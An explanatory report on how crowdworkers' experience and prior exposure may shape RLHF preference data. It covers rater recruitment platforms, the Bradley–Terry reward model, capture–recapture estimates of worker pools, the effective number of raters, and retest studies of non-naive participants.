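# Experienced Crowdworkers and Non-Naive Participants in Preference Data Collection

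## Background: paid raters and preference data

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called raters to compare the models' responses. A rater reads a prompt and two or more responses to it, then says which is best. Developers record these choices as preference data and use them to train models to give the kind of response that raters chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

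Many raters have long experience of paid online work. Behavioural scientists recruit participants from the same kinds of platform, and for more than a decade they have studied how this experience changes people's answers to surveys and experiments. Few studies have directly measured its effect on preference data. Most claims about experienced raters are therefore inferred from research on survey-takers, and they hold only to the extent that comparing two chatbot responses resembles filling in a questionnaire.

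### From one choice to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual entry in a preference dataset as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. For example, a user might ask why a loaf of bread did not rise. Response A names dead yeast as the likely cause and explains how to test for it, while Response B lists nine possible causes under nine headings. If a rater picks A, the dataset stores the prompt with A as the preferred response and B as the rejected one. The textbook warns that such labels are not ground truth. Raters make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and they may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. The entry also does not record who the rater was, how long they took or how many comparisons they had made before, so a collector who wants to study rater experience has to store that information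 separately.

At OpenAI the work is a little more elaborate. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of contractors open a task from a dashboard, read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. Their instructions ask for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which leaves a good deal to each contractor's judgement. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) also spoke to a contractor with experience at several AI companies who sometimes chose at random or picked the worst response on purpose, choices that look like any others in the format above.

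Developers next train a reward model, which gives each response a score. They usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) states it in the standard form:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

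Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are the scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

Training then compares the prediction with the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31; if the rater chose B, it is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is almost three times as strong. Over many similar pairs, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities match how often raters make each choice. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A, the gap between the scores settles near 1.0, whether the raters read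 both responses closely or followed a rule of picking the shorter one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the formula belongs to a family of models that treat choices as underlying scores plus random noise. The noise accounts for random slips, but a habit that many raters share ends up in the scores.

In the last step, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A second term in the objective keeps the language model close to its starting point. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability if the developer weights reward heavily against that second term. With a weight of 10, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 7.4, so two responses that were equally likely before training end up at 88%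 and 12%.

Human choices can also influence a model indirectly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines a "gold" set of comparisons that people verified with a "silver" set that language models labelled. A reward model trained only on the gold set then helps select further comparisons at scale, without more human supervision. This approach may involve fewer people, but each of their judgments can affect more of the final data.

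### Where raters come from

The oldest source of raters is the open task marketplace. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, and The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) describes how the site matched "requesters", who posted small jobs, with workers who earned a few cents for each. The jobs included labelling data, transcribing audio and answering surveys. A social psychologist's experiment could appear in the same list as a company's image-labelling job, and one worker could do both in an afternoon.

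According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026. The closure also removed its workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, two Amazon services for labelling and human review. Account holders can look up their transaction history until 28 January 2027, so anyone who needs those records to judge a dataset labelled on Mechanical Turk will have to save them by then.

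The closure also affects the evidence, because much of the research on experienced participants used this one marketplace. Nobody can repeat those studies there, and their findings apply to today's raters only to the extent that the people and the incentives are similar. Some of the workers certainly moved. Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, told CNBC that many had gone to competing platforms, and The Next Web names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies that now recruit people to train models.

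Prolific began as a panel for academic research and controls entry much more tightly. According to its *Methodological Justification Pack*, the company invites 13% of the people on its waiting list, and 55% of those pass the identity and quality checks, or about 7% of applicants. Researchers must pay at least $8 (£6) an hour. Since 2016 they have also been able to recruit participants by the number of studies they have completed. Damer (2016) introduced this filter on the company's blog as a response to participants' repeated exposure to research materials.

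Managed contractors are the third source, and probably the least familiar to behavioural scientists. Firms such as Mercor hire people for a specific client's project. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained, and some contractors only review others' work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Such workers may never have taken a paid survey, but they can gain long experience of a single project, under one set of instructions and one group of reviewers. The survey literature barely covers this situation.

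### What participants learn about getting paid

On Mechanical Turk, a requester could reject finished work and pay nothing for it. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rating, which Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* defines as the percentage of all submitted assignments that requesters approved. The lower rating did more harm than the loss of a few cents, because requesters could close a task to anyone below a chosen rating. They could also exclude workers with too few approved tasks or require the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gave to workers with superior performance over thousands of tasks. Requesters could create their own qualifications too. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* suggests, for example, one that tracks a worker's accuracy on the requester's earlier jobs.

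*Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) reports that most academic researchers required a 95% approval rating and at least 100 completed tasks. The task minimum did most of the screening. Amazon displayed a 100% rating for everyone with fewer than 100 submitted assignments, so a rating threshold alone let in every newcomer. Low ratings were also rare. Robinson and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to recruit workers rated below 90%, which brought in 30 responses in ten days. A high rating was therefore weak evidence of good judgment, but workers who lost it could also lose access to other tasks. Robinson and colleagues think worry about rejection is part of the reason most workers made a good effort.

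The same worry gives people a reason to find out what requesters accept. Prolific tells them fairly directly in *Why was my submission rejected?*, which lists reasons such as unusually fast completion, failed attention checks, a few words where the study asked for a paragraph, and text written with AI tools. Too many rejections lead to removal from the platform. But Prolific's *Who should I reject?* forbids researchers from rejecting someone merely for scoring below a threshold on a measure inside the study, such as accuracy. The rule is fair to participants, but it means they are told when they are visibly careless and seldom when their judgment is poor.

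Preference ratings are harder to check, because many comparisons have no agreed right answer. Developers can check raters against one another or against "gold" labels that the designers wrote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists both among a designer's choices, along with whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected responses. Under such a rule, raters do well by predicting the expected answer, which may differ from their own. The managers of at least one OpenAI project seem to assume that contractors learn from feedback. They tell reviewers not to explain why they suspect someone of using AI, since it is "easier for them to hide if they know what you look for" (quoted in Cox). The Communications Workers of America report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and loss of access to work among the working conditions of data workers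 in the United States.

These rules give raters a motive to learn shortcuts, but they are not evidence that raters do learn them, or that any such shortcut affects which response a rater prefers.

### Tenure, familiarity and effort

"Experienced" can mean several things. Tenure is how much work a person has done on a platform or project, counted in tasks, hours or months. Non-naivety is having met the same or similar materials, procedures or questions before. The two often go together, and they usually did on Mechanical Turk, where many psychologists were using the same few tests. In a 2016 Mechanical Turk sample reported in *Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019), the median participant had completed 1,000 tasks and spent ten hours a week on the platform.

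In other settings, a participant's experience does not show whether they are naive about a particular task. *Online panels in social science research* points out that members of commercial survey panels also complete many studies, but that those studies rarely include the materials of basic behavioural science. A long-standing panel member may therefore still be naive about a famous laboratory puzzle. Someone on their first day may already know the answer from a book or a newspaper. Likewise, a rater who has completed 5,000 transcription jobs may never have compared two chatbot responses.

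A professional participant is someone who does many paid studies or tasks and spends substantial time on them. Pawloski, who started on Mechanical Turk in 2008 and went full time in 2012 after losing a job, is a clear example. Hillygus, Jackson and Young (2014), in *Professional respondents in non-probability online panels*, found that researchers disagreed on the threshold, with some setting it at four surveys a month and others at thirty.

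Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough to be accepted, with less thought than the question needs. It concerns effort on the present task, so raters can satisfice or answer carefully whatever their level of experience.

### Recruited or created

Hillygus and colleagues also separate two explanations for why professional respondents differ from other people, selection and conditioning, which researchers had tended to measure in the same way. The selection explanation is that people who want the money sign up for many studies, and that they already differed from everyone else before their first one. The conditioning explanation is that taking part repeatedly teaches people about the questions, the topic or the procedure, which changes their answers. Researchers on both sides usually count how many surveys a person has taken, but they can't tell from the count alone which process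 produced a difference.

Hillygus and colleagues used a 2010 YouGov election survey of 1,000 American adults, and asked participants how many surveys they had taken in the past four weeks and how many panels they belonged to. Among those who had taken five or more surveys, 31% answered all four political knowledge questions correctly, compared with 51% of the rest. Research on conditioning would lead one to expect the opposite, since people who stay in long-running political studies tend to become more interested in politics. The researchers suspect a selection effect, in which frequent survey-takers join for the payment and occasional ones because the subject interests them. This is a plausible conjecture, but the survey did not measure motives.

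People who belonged to many panels also gave more "don't know" answers, skipped more questions and typed more junk into text boxes. This may reflect satisficing, but some of them may not have known the answers. When Hillygus and colleagues took political knowledge into account, the link between experience and these behaviors was no longer statistically significant in five of six tests.

Removing the professionals would not have improved the sample either, because their political knowledge was closer to the general public's. Of the respondents in a single panel, 91% knew which party controlled the House of Representatives, compared with 74% of those in three or more panels and 38% of the public in a telephone poll.

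In preference data, selection could be mistaken for learning. Suppose that half of 100 new raters choose the longer response in 70% of close pairs and the other half do so in 50%, for an average of 60%. A year later, 40 of the first group are still working but only 10 of the second, perhaps because reviewers also preferred longer responses. Together, the remaining 50 choose the longer response 66% of the time. Comparing them with new recruits, who still average 60%, would suggest that experience makes raters prefer longer responses, although no rater changed. Selection can also hide real conditioning among the raters who stay, if those most prone to a habit quit early.

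Where experience does change raters, it may make them more skilled. Someone who has compared thousands of responses may know which factual errors are easy to miss, and may apply the instructions more evenly than a beginner. Some of the survey research that Hillygus and colleagues review suggests this, since experienced panel members gave more consistent answers across related questions. Or experience may lead raters to follow rules that were rewarded before, such as choosing the longer response or the one with more headings. The same review includes a study in which experienced participants were more likely to pick the first option on the list. A skilled rater and one who follows such rules out of habit might both work quickly and agree with their own earlier choices, so speed and consistency are not enough to tell them apart.

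## Measuring how experienced a rater pool is

A collector needs to know how much experience raters have before asking whether it has changed their judgments. There are five practical measures: the number of tasks raters say they have done, the number in a platform's logs, months of membership, earlier exposure to the same task, and each rater's share of a dataset's labels. These measures can differ widely for the same person. For example, someone with ten years of online work but no practice in comparing chatbot responses might supply a fifth of the labels in a new dataset.

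### Task counts, months and exposure

Asking raters about their past work costs almost nothing, and it is the only measure that covers work on several platforms. The answers can show rough differences between sources of participants. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, people from Mechanical Turk and the recruitment service CloudResearch reported taking more surveys in the past year than people from Prolific. People from SONA, which universities use to run student participant pools, reported the fewest. But these reports depend on memory and on what each person counts as a separate task, and raters may exaggerate if they think the people running a project want experienced raters.

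Self-reported hours may be a poor measure of experience. One group of psychologists surveyed 300 Mechanical Turk workers and matched their answers to records of the academic studies they had completed. The workers who had completed the most studies did not report spending more time on the site than the others, so a question about hours would not have identified them. They may have chosen academic studies more often.

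People also forget particular tasks. For *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015) invited people back to repeat the same tasks up to a month later, so they knew exactly who had seen the materials. They warn that self-reported participation "does not identify all prior participants" (quoted in Boyes, 2016, *Brain power*). Self-reports also did not identify the people on whom earlier participation had a particularly large effect. A "no" is therefore weak evidence that a rater is naive, and the proportion who answer "yes" probably understates exposure.

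Platform logs don't rely on workers' memory, but each covers only one platform, and outsiders often cannot see them. Amazon did not give researchers the task histories of Mechanical Turk workers, so Robinson and colleagues used the database of TurkPrime, a company that helped researchers run studies on the site. For each worker, they looked up the most demanding entry requirement the worker had ever met. Someone who had entered a study open only to people with 1,000 completed tasks must have completed at least that many. This gives only a minimum, so a veteran who never took a study with a high requirement looks like a beginner. Experienced workers also look like beginners when they change platforms. Those who moved to Prolific when Mechanical Turk closed started there with no completed studies.

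Months of membership are a weaker guide to how much work a rater has done, because they include time away. One rater may have completed 10 tasks and another 10,000 even though they joined in the same week. Membership length is more useful for working out when a rater started, for example to check whether they learned the job under an older version of the instructions.

None of these counts shows whether a rater has seen the current task before. Robinson and colleagues compared workers who had completed fewer than 50 tasks with a standard sample of workers who had completed more than 100 and had an approval rating of at least 95%. Among the newcomers, 28% said they had already seen the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the standard sample, 75% said they had seen it, but only 6% remembered another classic question, about the height of Mount Everest.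 Task counts were therefore a fair guide to exposure to the first test but almost useless for the second. These figures are also self-reported, so true exposure may be higher.

In preference data, "the same task" could mean the same prompt, the same instructions or the general job of comparing responses. A rater can be new to every prompt and still have spent months learning one team's idea of a good response. The collector can log all three kinds of exposure from the start of a project, with a stable identifier for each rater and a date for each judgment, but reconstructing them afterwards is much harder.

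### How many people a laboratory reaches

The psychologists who ran the survey of 300 workers pooled their records with those of several collaborators to test how common repeat participants were on Mechanical Turk. Researchers using the site tended to assume they would be rare, since Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers. The pooled records covered 132 batches of academic work, in which 7,498 people completed 16,408 tasks. The most prolific 1% of these workers completed 11% of the tasks, and the most prolific 10% completed 41%.

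*The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues, 2015) combines records from seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia. The records cover 114,460 sessions by 33,408 workers from January 2012 to March 2015. Thirty-six percent of the workers had taken part in studies at more than one of the laboratories. The real overlap must have been larger, because hundreds of other laboratories were also using Mechanical Turk.

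To estimate how many workers they had not seen, Stewart and colleagues used capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then returns later and checks how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. With survey participants, the worker's identifier serves as the mark. Suppose that a laboratory recruits 500 people in March and 500 in April, and finds 34 people in both samples. The March sample makes up 34/500, or 6.8%, of the April sample. If April's participants are a fair sample of the pool, the March sample should also make up about 6.8% of the pool:

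$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{500 \times 500}{34} \approx 7{,}350$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two samples and $m$ is the number of people in both. Stewart and colleagues also report a real case from two surveys that ran at the same time in spring 2015. One reached 9,950 workers and the other 3,014, and 1,839 took both. The formula gives a pool of about 16,300.

The analysis of the seven laboratories used a version of the method that allows people to join and leave, and treated each quarter of a year as a new catch. The average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in a quarter, and the seven together about 11,800. About 26% of workers left each quarter and were replaced by others. At that rate, half would be gone after roughly seven months, and only about 30% would remain after a year.

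The simple formula assumes that everyone in the pool is equally likely to turn up. Suppose a pool of 10,000 includes 1,000 keen workers who fill half of every sample. Two samples of 500 would then share about 69 people, and the formula would put the pool at only 3,600. Stewart and colleagues found more very frequent participants than their model predicted. Leaving out everyone who appeared in ten or more of the thirteen quarters raised their combined estimate only from 11,800 to 12,400. This is reassuring, although the remaining workers could still have differed in keenness.

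The estimated pool size also depended on how a laboratory recruited. It was 3,400 for the smallest batches of places and 11,400 for the largest, but higher pay did not increase it. Stewart and colleagues suggest that active workers look for new tasks and fill small batches before others see them. The figure of 7,300 is therefore an estimate of how many people an average laboratory could reach by its usual methods, and a laboratory with different methods might have reached more.

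### A large pool and a small core

Robinson and colleagues found 250,810 workers who had completed at least one task through TurkPrime, more than 226,500 of them in the United States. Between 80,000 and 85,000 American workers were active in each year from 2016 to 2018, and over half of them were new that year. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2017) had already shown that the pool was large in an independent survey, which collected responses from 40,000 different workers over 28 months. Both counts are consistent with the estimate by Stewart and colleagues, which covers shorter periods and only the people who reached a particular laboratory's studies.

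A small group of workers completed most of the tasks in the TurkPrime data. The 72.4% of workers with fewer than 1,000 completed tasks took 12.3% of the tasks, while the 11.3% with more than 5,000 took nearly two-thirds. The most active 5.7%, or about 4,800 Americans in an average year, took 42.2%. Most answers therefore came from workers who had completed more than 5,000 tasks, even though the typical worker was fairly inexperienced. A vendor's figure for the median tenure of its raters may be accurate and still badly understate the experience behind the data, so the collector should also ask for tenure weighted by labels.

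The way Robinson and colleagues inferred task histories may exaggerate this contrast somewhat. Workers who took many studies had more chances to enter one with a high experience requirement, so the busiest workers would look more experienced than the rest even if everyone had the same history outside TurkPrime. This seems unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

It is also somewhat unclear why so few workers did so much of the work. Robinson and colleagues say experienced workers may have spent more time on the site or used software to grab good tasks, but they mainly blame researchers, whose usual entry rules shut out the close to 35% of workers who had completed fewer than 100 tasks. Yet their experiment suggests that removing the rules would have changed little. When they opened a study to everyone, only seven of about 250 participants had completed fewer than 100 tasks, and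 63% had completed at least 5,000. They recruited many newcomers only when they excluded everyone else.

Those newcomers did fairly well. In the first of two studies, 79% of them passed all four attention checks, compared with 81% of the standard sample. In the second, the figures were 79% and 91%. On a long personality questionnaire, the newcomers answered opposite statements slightly more consistently in the first study and about equally so in the second. They also took longer, about 18 minutes in the first study and 19 in the second, compared with 12 or 13 for the standard sample. They scored lower on the Cognitive Reflection Test, probably because fewer of them had seen it before.

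This is moderate evidence against treating a short task history as a sign of poor work when hiring raters, but it comes from short questionnaires and simple experiments. Robinson and colleagues point out that they had no data on long written answers or tasks lasting an hour or more, which are closer to a day of comparing technical responses. Newcomers' availability is also less certain than it looks. When the researchers invited 100 supposedly inexperienced workers at random, 48 completed the study, but the invitation list included anyone who had done between 1 and 100 tasks in the past thirty days, so it could have included experienced workers who had done few tasks recently.

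### The effective number of raters

The last of the five measures, each rater's share of the labels, indicates influence more than experience. A rater who supplies a fifth of a dataset may have started last month, but that share determines how much the rater's habits can affect the data. Anyone with rater identifiers can calculate it.

A simple headcount gives the same weight to someone who supplied ten labels and someone who supplied ten thousand. The effective number of raters corrects for this:

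$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all labels that came from rater $i$. If 40 raters supply equal shares, the effective number is 40. Now suppose that 5 of the 40 supply 80% of the labels in equal shares, and the other 35 supply the remaining 20% equally. Each of the five has a share of 0.16, and each of the rest has about 0.0057. The sum of the squares is

$$5 \times 0.16^2 + 35 \times 0.0057^2 \approx 0.128 + 0.001 = 0.129$$

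and the effective number is 1/0.129, or about 7.7. The sum itself is the chance that two labels drawn at random came from the same person. It is about 13% here, compared with 2.5% when all 40 contribute equally.

The effective number also shows how well individual tastes cancel out. Suppose raters' tendency to choose the longer response varies independently from person to person, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In a dataset with 40 equal contributors, the average tendency would have a standard deviation of 10/√40, or 1.6 points. With 7.7 effective raters, it would be 3.6 points, more than twice as large, so a low effective number is a reason to worry about a few people's quirks. Even a high effective number doesn't rule out bias from a shortcut that all the raters have learned, because a shared habit doesn't cancel out.

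The effective number of workers also helps explain why studies of Mechanical Turk gave such different sizes for the pool. When some people are more likely to turn up than others, the overlap between two samples estimates the effective size of the pool. In the example of 10,000 people with 1,000 keen workers, capture–recapture and the calculation from each person's chance of being in a sample both give 3,600. A laboratory that repeatedly samples a site with tens of thousands of workers could therefore see as much overlap as if the site had several thousand.

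The measured experience of a rater pool depends on what the collector counts as a label. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four yields 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so counting comparisons would make a rater who ranked nine responses at a time appear to have done six times as much as one who ranked four. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI divided the training loss for each prompt by the number of comparisons. This gave each ranking the same weight, so rankings are the better unit for calculating each rater's share of that dataset.

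The collector should also repeat the calculation for each language or subject. A dataset with hundreds of effective raters overall might depend on three people for its medical prompts.

### Concentration in preference datasets

Published descriptions often give the number of raters but only partial information about each rater's share of the work. The figures for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *WebGPT* (2021) describes the data for an OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives the number of raters for two open datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. *IndoPref* (2025) introduces a dataset of preferences between Indonesian responses. The last column of the table shows the largest effective number of raters consistent with these figures.

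| Dataset | Raters | Where they came from | Effective raters, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 | Upwork and Surge AI | 18 |
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Upwork and Scale AI | About 40 |
| Helpful-and-harmless, main group | About 30 | Upwork and Mechanical Turk | 20–22 |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | Scale AI | About 1,000 |
| MultiPref | 189 | Prolific | 189 |
| IndoPref | 17 | Students and professionals | 17 |

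A ceiling equal to the headcount assumes that all raters contributed equally, so the true effective number is almost certainly lower. In WebGPT, the five most active contractors supplied around half of the data, counting written demonstrations as well as comparisons. If each of the five supplied 10% and the other 51 shared the rest equally, there were about 18 effective raters. If one of the five supplied nearly all of that half, the number could be as low as 5. The top-five share is useful to know, but a collector who publishes it could just as easily publish the effective number.

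Anthropic regularly sent high-priority tasks to a group of around 30 "select" workers. Roughly half came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and the rest were Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters qualification. In a typical week the Mechanical Turk half supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons, partly because its members opted in to more work. Even if the work was split equally within each half, the group had only 20 to 22 effective raters. The Masters' large share is also an indirect sign of tenure, because they were already veterans of online work when they started, though they may still have been new to comparing chatbot responses.

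OpenAI kept the InstructGPT team of raters small because it was easier to communicate closely with a few people who did the task full time. To save money, it usually collected only one rater's judgment on each comparison. To test whether its reward models had merely learned the preferences of particular raters, OpenAI split the raters into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those left out.

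This evidence comes directly from preference labels, and the small gap suggests that the reward models mostly learned what the raters had in common. That could be good judgment or a shared shortcut, since the reward models would have predicted the left-out group equally well in either case. All five groups had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and could ask questions in the same chat room, so they could have picked up the same shortcut.

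The more recent open datasets generally have more raters, though specialised collections such as IndoPref can still have very few. Reported headcounts need checking, because they can differ for the same dataset. *Diverging Preferences* gives 189 raters for MultiPref, with an average of 225 examples each, while *RE-PO* (2025) counts 227 in the official training split alone. If the number of labels is the same, the larger count lowers the average to about 187. MultiPref's release includes rater identifiers, so anyone who uses the data can count the raters in their own copy and calculate each rater's share of the labels. *RE-PO* uses the identifiers to estimate how reliable each rater is, which would be impossible without them.

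Filtering can change each rater's share of the data after collection. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgments on each pair, kept the three that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. A rater who often disagrees with the others will therefore have a smaller share of the released data than of the judgments collected. That is sensible if the rater was careless. But if four raters chose the longer response out of habit and a fifth read both closely and preferred the shorter one, the filter would remove the careful rater's judgment. A collector who keeps the discarded judgments can check whether this has happened.

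Tenure is harder to recover than concentration. IndoPref describes its raters by occupation, field and age, and MultiPref's collectors asked about education. Neither shows how many tasks a person had done before or how long they had worked on the project. A 20-year-old student could have rated thousands of responses for another company. Identifiers show how many labels each rater contributed to the dataset, and dates would show the order in which they did the work, but information about earlier experience has to come from the platform or the raters. Anyone buying preference data should ask for it before the vendor closes the project, because if identifiers are stripped from the delivered files, there may be no way to connect a judgment with a person's history.

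## Checking whether earlier participation changes answers

A rater's history matters to a collector only if it changes the rater's choices. A good way to test this is to give the same people the same task twice. Each person is then compared with themselves, so a change between attempts suggests that participants learned or remembered something, or grew tired of the task. Comparing veterans with newcomers can't show whether experience changes choices, because selection could explain any difference between the groups.

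### Twelve tasks, done twice

Chandler and colleagues ran this test with people who had taken part online in Many Labs, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments. They invited these people back a few days, a week or a month later to do the same 12 tasks. Such experiments usually show different groups different versions of a question, called conditions, and measure how much the answers differ. Some returning participants saw the same condition as before, and others saw a different one.

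The effects were still present the second time, but smaller. The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant* reports that the average Cohen's *d* fell from 0.82 to 0.63. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring group gives a higher answer than a random person from the other group about 72% of the time when *d* is 0.82, and about 67% of the time when it is 0.63.

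A fall of this size reduces a study's statistical power. With 24 people in each condition, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.82, but only a 59% chance of detecting one of 0.63. Restoring the 80% chance requires 40 people per condition, about two-thirds more. Boyes puts the fall at about 25% and also notes that the loss of power can be surprisingly large.

The effects fell most among people who switched conditions. *Crowdsourcing Samples in Cognitive Science* (2017), a review by Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci, suggests that what people remember from the other condition affects their later judgments. Two of the three had worked on the original experiment. The question about the height of Mount Everest shows how this could happen. One group says whether the mountain is higher or lower than 2,000 feet, and the other says whether it is higher or lower than 45,000 feet.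 Everyone then estimates the height, and people who see the larger number tend to give larger estimates.

Suppose the two groups' estimates average 15,000 and 35,000 feet, a gap of 20,000. A week later, everyone sees the other group's number, and each person gives their earlier estimate one-fifth of the weight in their new one. The averages become 19,000 and 31,000, and the gap shrinks to 12,000. People who see the same number twice have no reason to change their estimates, so their gap stays at 20,000.

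Memory of this kind would also fade, and the review reports that effects shrank more when little time had passed. But memory probably isn't the whole explanation, because effects apparently also shrank somewhat among people who saw the same condition twice. Chandler and colleagues wrote that there was "no direct evidence of a mechanism" (quoted by the Association for Psychological Science), but suggested practice, further thought about the questions, and a wish to perform in a certain way as possible causes.

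### Tasks that resist repetition

Two years later, a similar study gave the opposite result. *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology* (Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues, 2017) repeated nine well-known experiments on Mechanical Turk: three on perception and action, three on memory and three on language. The researchers published their plan before collecting the data. They recruited about 200 people for each experiment and invited them back three or four days later, aiming for 80 people to repeat it with the same materials and 80 to repeat it with new ones.

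All nine effects appeared on both visits, and none shrank. The researchers had planned to test whether a 25% fall or no fall fitted the data better, but dropped the comparison because the effects were, if anything, slightly larger on the second visit. Repeating the old materials or using new ones made no difference. The delay between visits was short, which should have helped participants remember the experiment.

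The flanker task, one of the nine, shows why repetition had so little influence. Participants respond to the middle letter in a row as fast as they can. They are slower when the letters around it differ, as in AAEAA, than when all five match. Someone who needs 550 milliseconds for a mixed row and 500 for a matching one may need only 500 and 450 after practice, but the gap is still 50 milliseconds. Response times in the study did often fall on the second visit.

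Zwaan and colleagues point to two features that their tasks share. Each participant completes both conditions in a single session, so neither is left to discover later. The purpose is also hard to guess, and guessing it would have little effect, since few people can deliberately respond 50 milliseconds slower on certain trials. In the experiments that Chandler and colleagues repeated, by contrast, people could reconsider an earlier judgment and move it toward what seemed to be the correct answer.

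This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. The researchers chose effects they knew to be robust, and none of their nine tasks asked for an opinion or a considered judgment. They also warn that some participants may have encountered similar experiments before their first visit, and that less basic versions of these effects might not persist with repetition. The result is good evidence that experience does not weaken every kind of response, but it provides little evidence about whether experience changes what people prefer.

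### Learning what pays

Economic games resemble preference ratings more closely, because participants can learn which answer serves them best. In a typical game, four strangers each receive 40 cents and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player who puts in all 40 cents gets only 20 cents back from that contribution, so each player earns most by keeping the money, although all four would double their money if everyone contributed everything.

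Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Social heuristics shape intuitive cooperation*, studied how people play such games when they have little time to think. They hypothesized that cooperation usually benefits people in everyday life, so it becomes a habit they fall back on when deciding quickly. Over a series of games on Mechanical Turk, however, workers' intuitive choices moved away from cooperation and toward the choice that earned a player the most, according to the review by Stewart and colleagues. Stewart and colleagues use this as an example of how an effect can shrink when experience changes only one of the two things being compared. If quick choices become more selfish and slow ones stay the same, the difference between them narrows.

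The finding matters here because experience can change even the fast answers that experimenters ask for when they want an unconsidered response. However, workers came and went during those years, so part of the shift could reflect changes in who was playing. Researchers also disagree about whether deciding quickly makes people more cooperative. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, explain that many participants in the main studies ignored the time limit, and that quick decisions looked more cooperative only when the analysis left those people out. Excluding them can distort the comparison if they were also less cooperative. Isler and colleagues designed improved tests, which supported the original hypothesis.

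After another group failed to reproduce an effect, DeVoe and House (2016) tested participants' experience as an explanation. They compared replications among Mechanical Turk workers who were naive to academic studies with replications among experienced workers. Zwaan and colleagues cite the result as a case where non-naive participants may have caused a replication to fail, and Stewart and colleagues report in their review at least some evidence of effects that replicate only with naive participants. Comparing different groups of workers provides weaker evidence than retesting the same people, because selection could also explain the result.

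### Differences between panels

*Online panels in social science research* compares participants from Mechanical Turk with those from Prime Panels, a service that recruits from several commercial survey panels. The researchers removed people who failed a short test of English and attention, which left 446 participants from Mechanical Turk and 534 from Prime Panels. Everyone took part in several classic experiments and said after each one whether they had seen it before.

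| Experiment | Seen before, Mechanical Turk | Seen before, Prime Panels | Effect among people who had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley dilemma | 61% | 11% | Smaller |
| Disease problem | 25% | 7% | No detectable difference |
| Height of Mount Everest | 6% | 7% | Too few people to judge |

In the trolley dilemma, people judge whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five. Most would turn a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but would not push a bystander in front of it. On Prime Panels, 89% would turn the trolley and 31% would push the bystander, a gap of 58 percentage points. On Mechanical Turk, the figures were 78% and 31%, a gap of 48 points. The gap was smaller among people who had seen the dilemma before, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, marital status and race.

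The researchers then removed everyone on Mechanical Turk who had seen the dilemma. Among the 173 workers who remained, 86% would turn the trolley and 34% would push the bystander. The gap between these two answers had grown only from 48 to 51 points. On the scale of the statistical model, the difference from Prime Panels fell from 0.80 to 0.48. It was no longer statistically significant, but the margin of error was wide enough to include the original value, so the researchers' claim that the difference disappeared is a little too strong. Prior exposure probably explains some of the difference between the two sources, but the data can't show how much.

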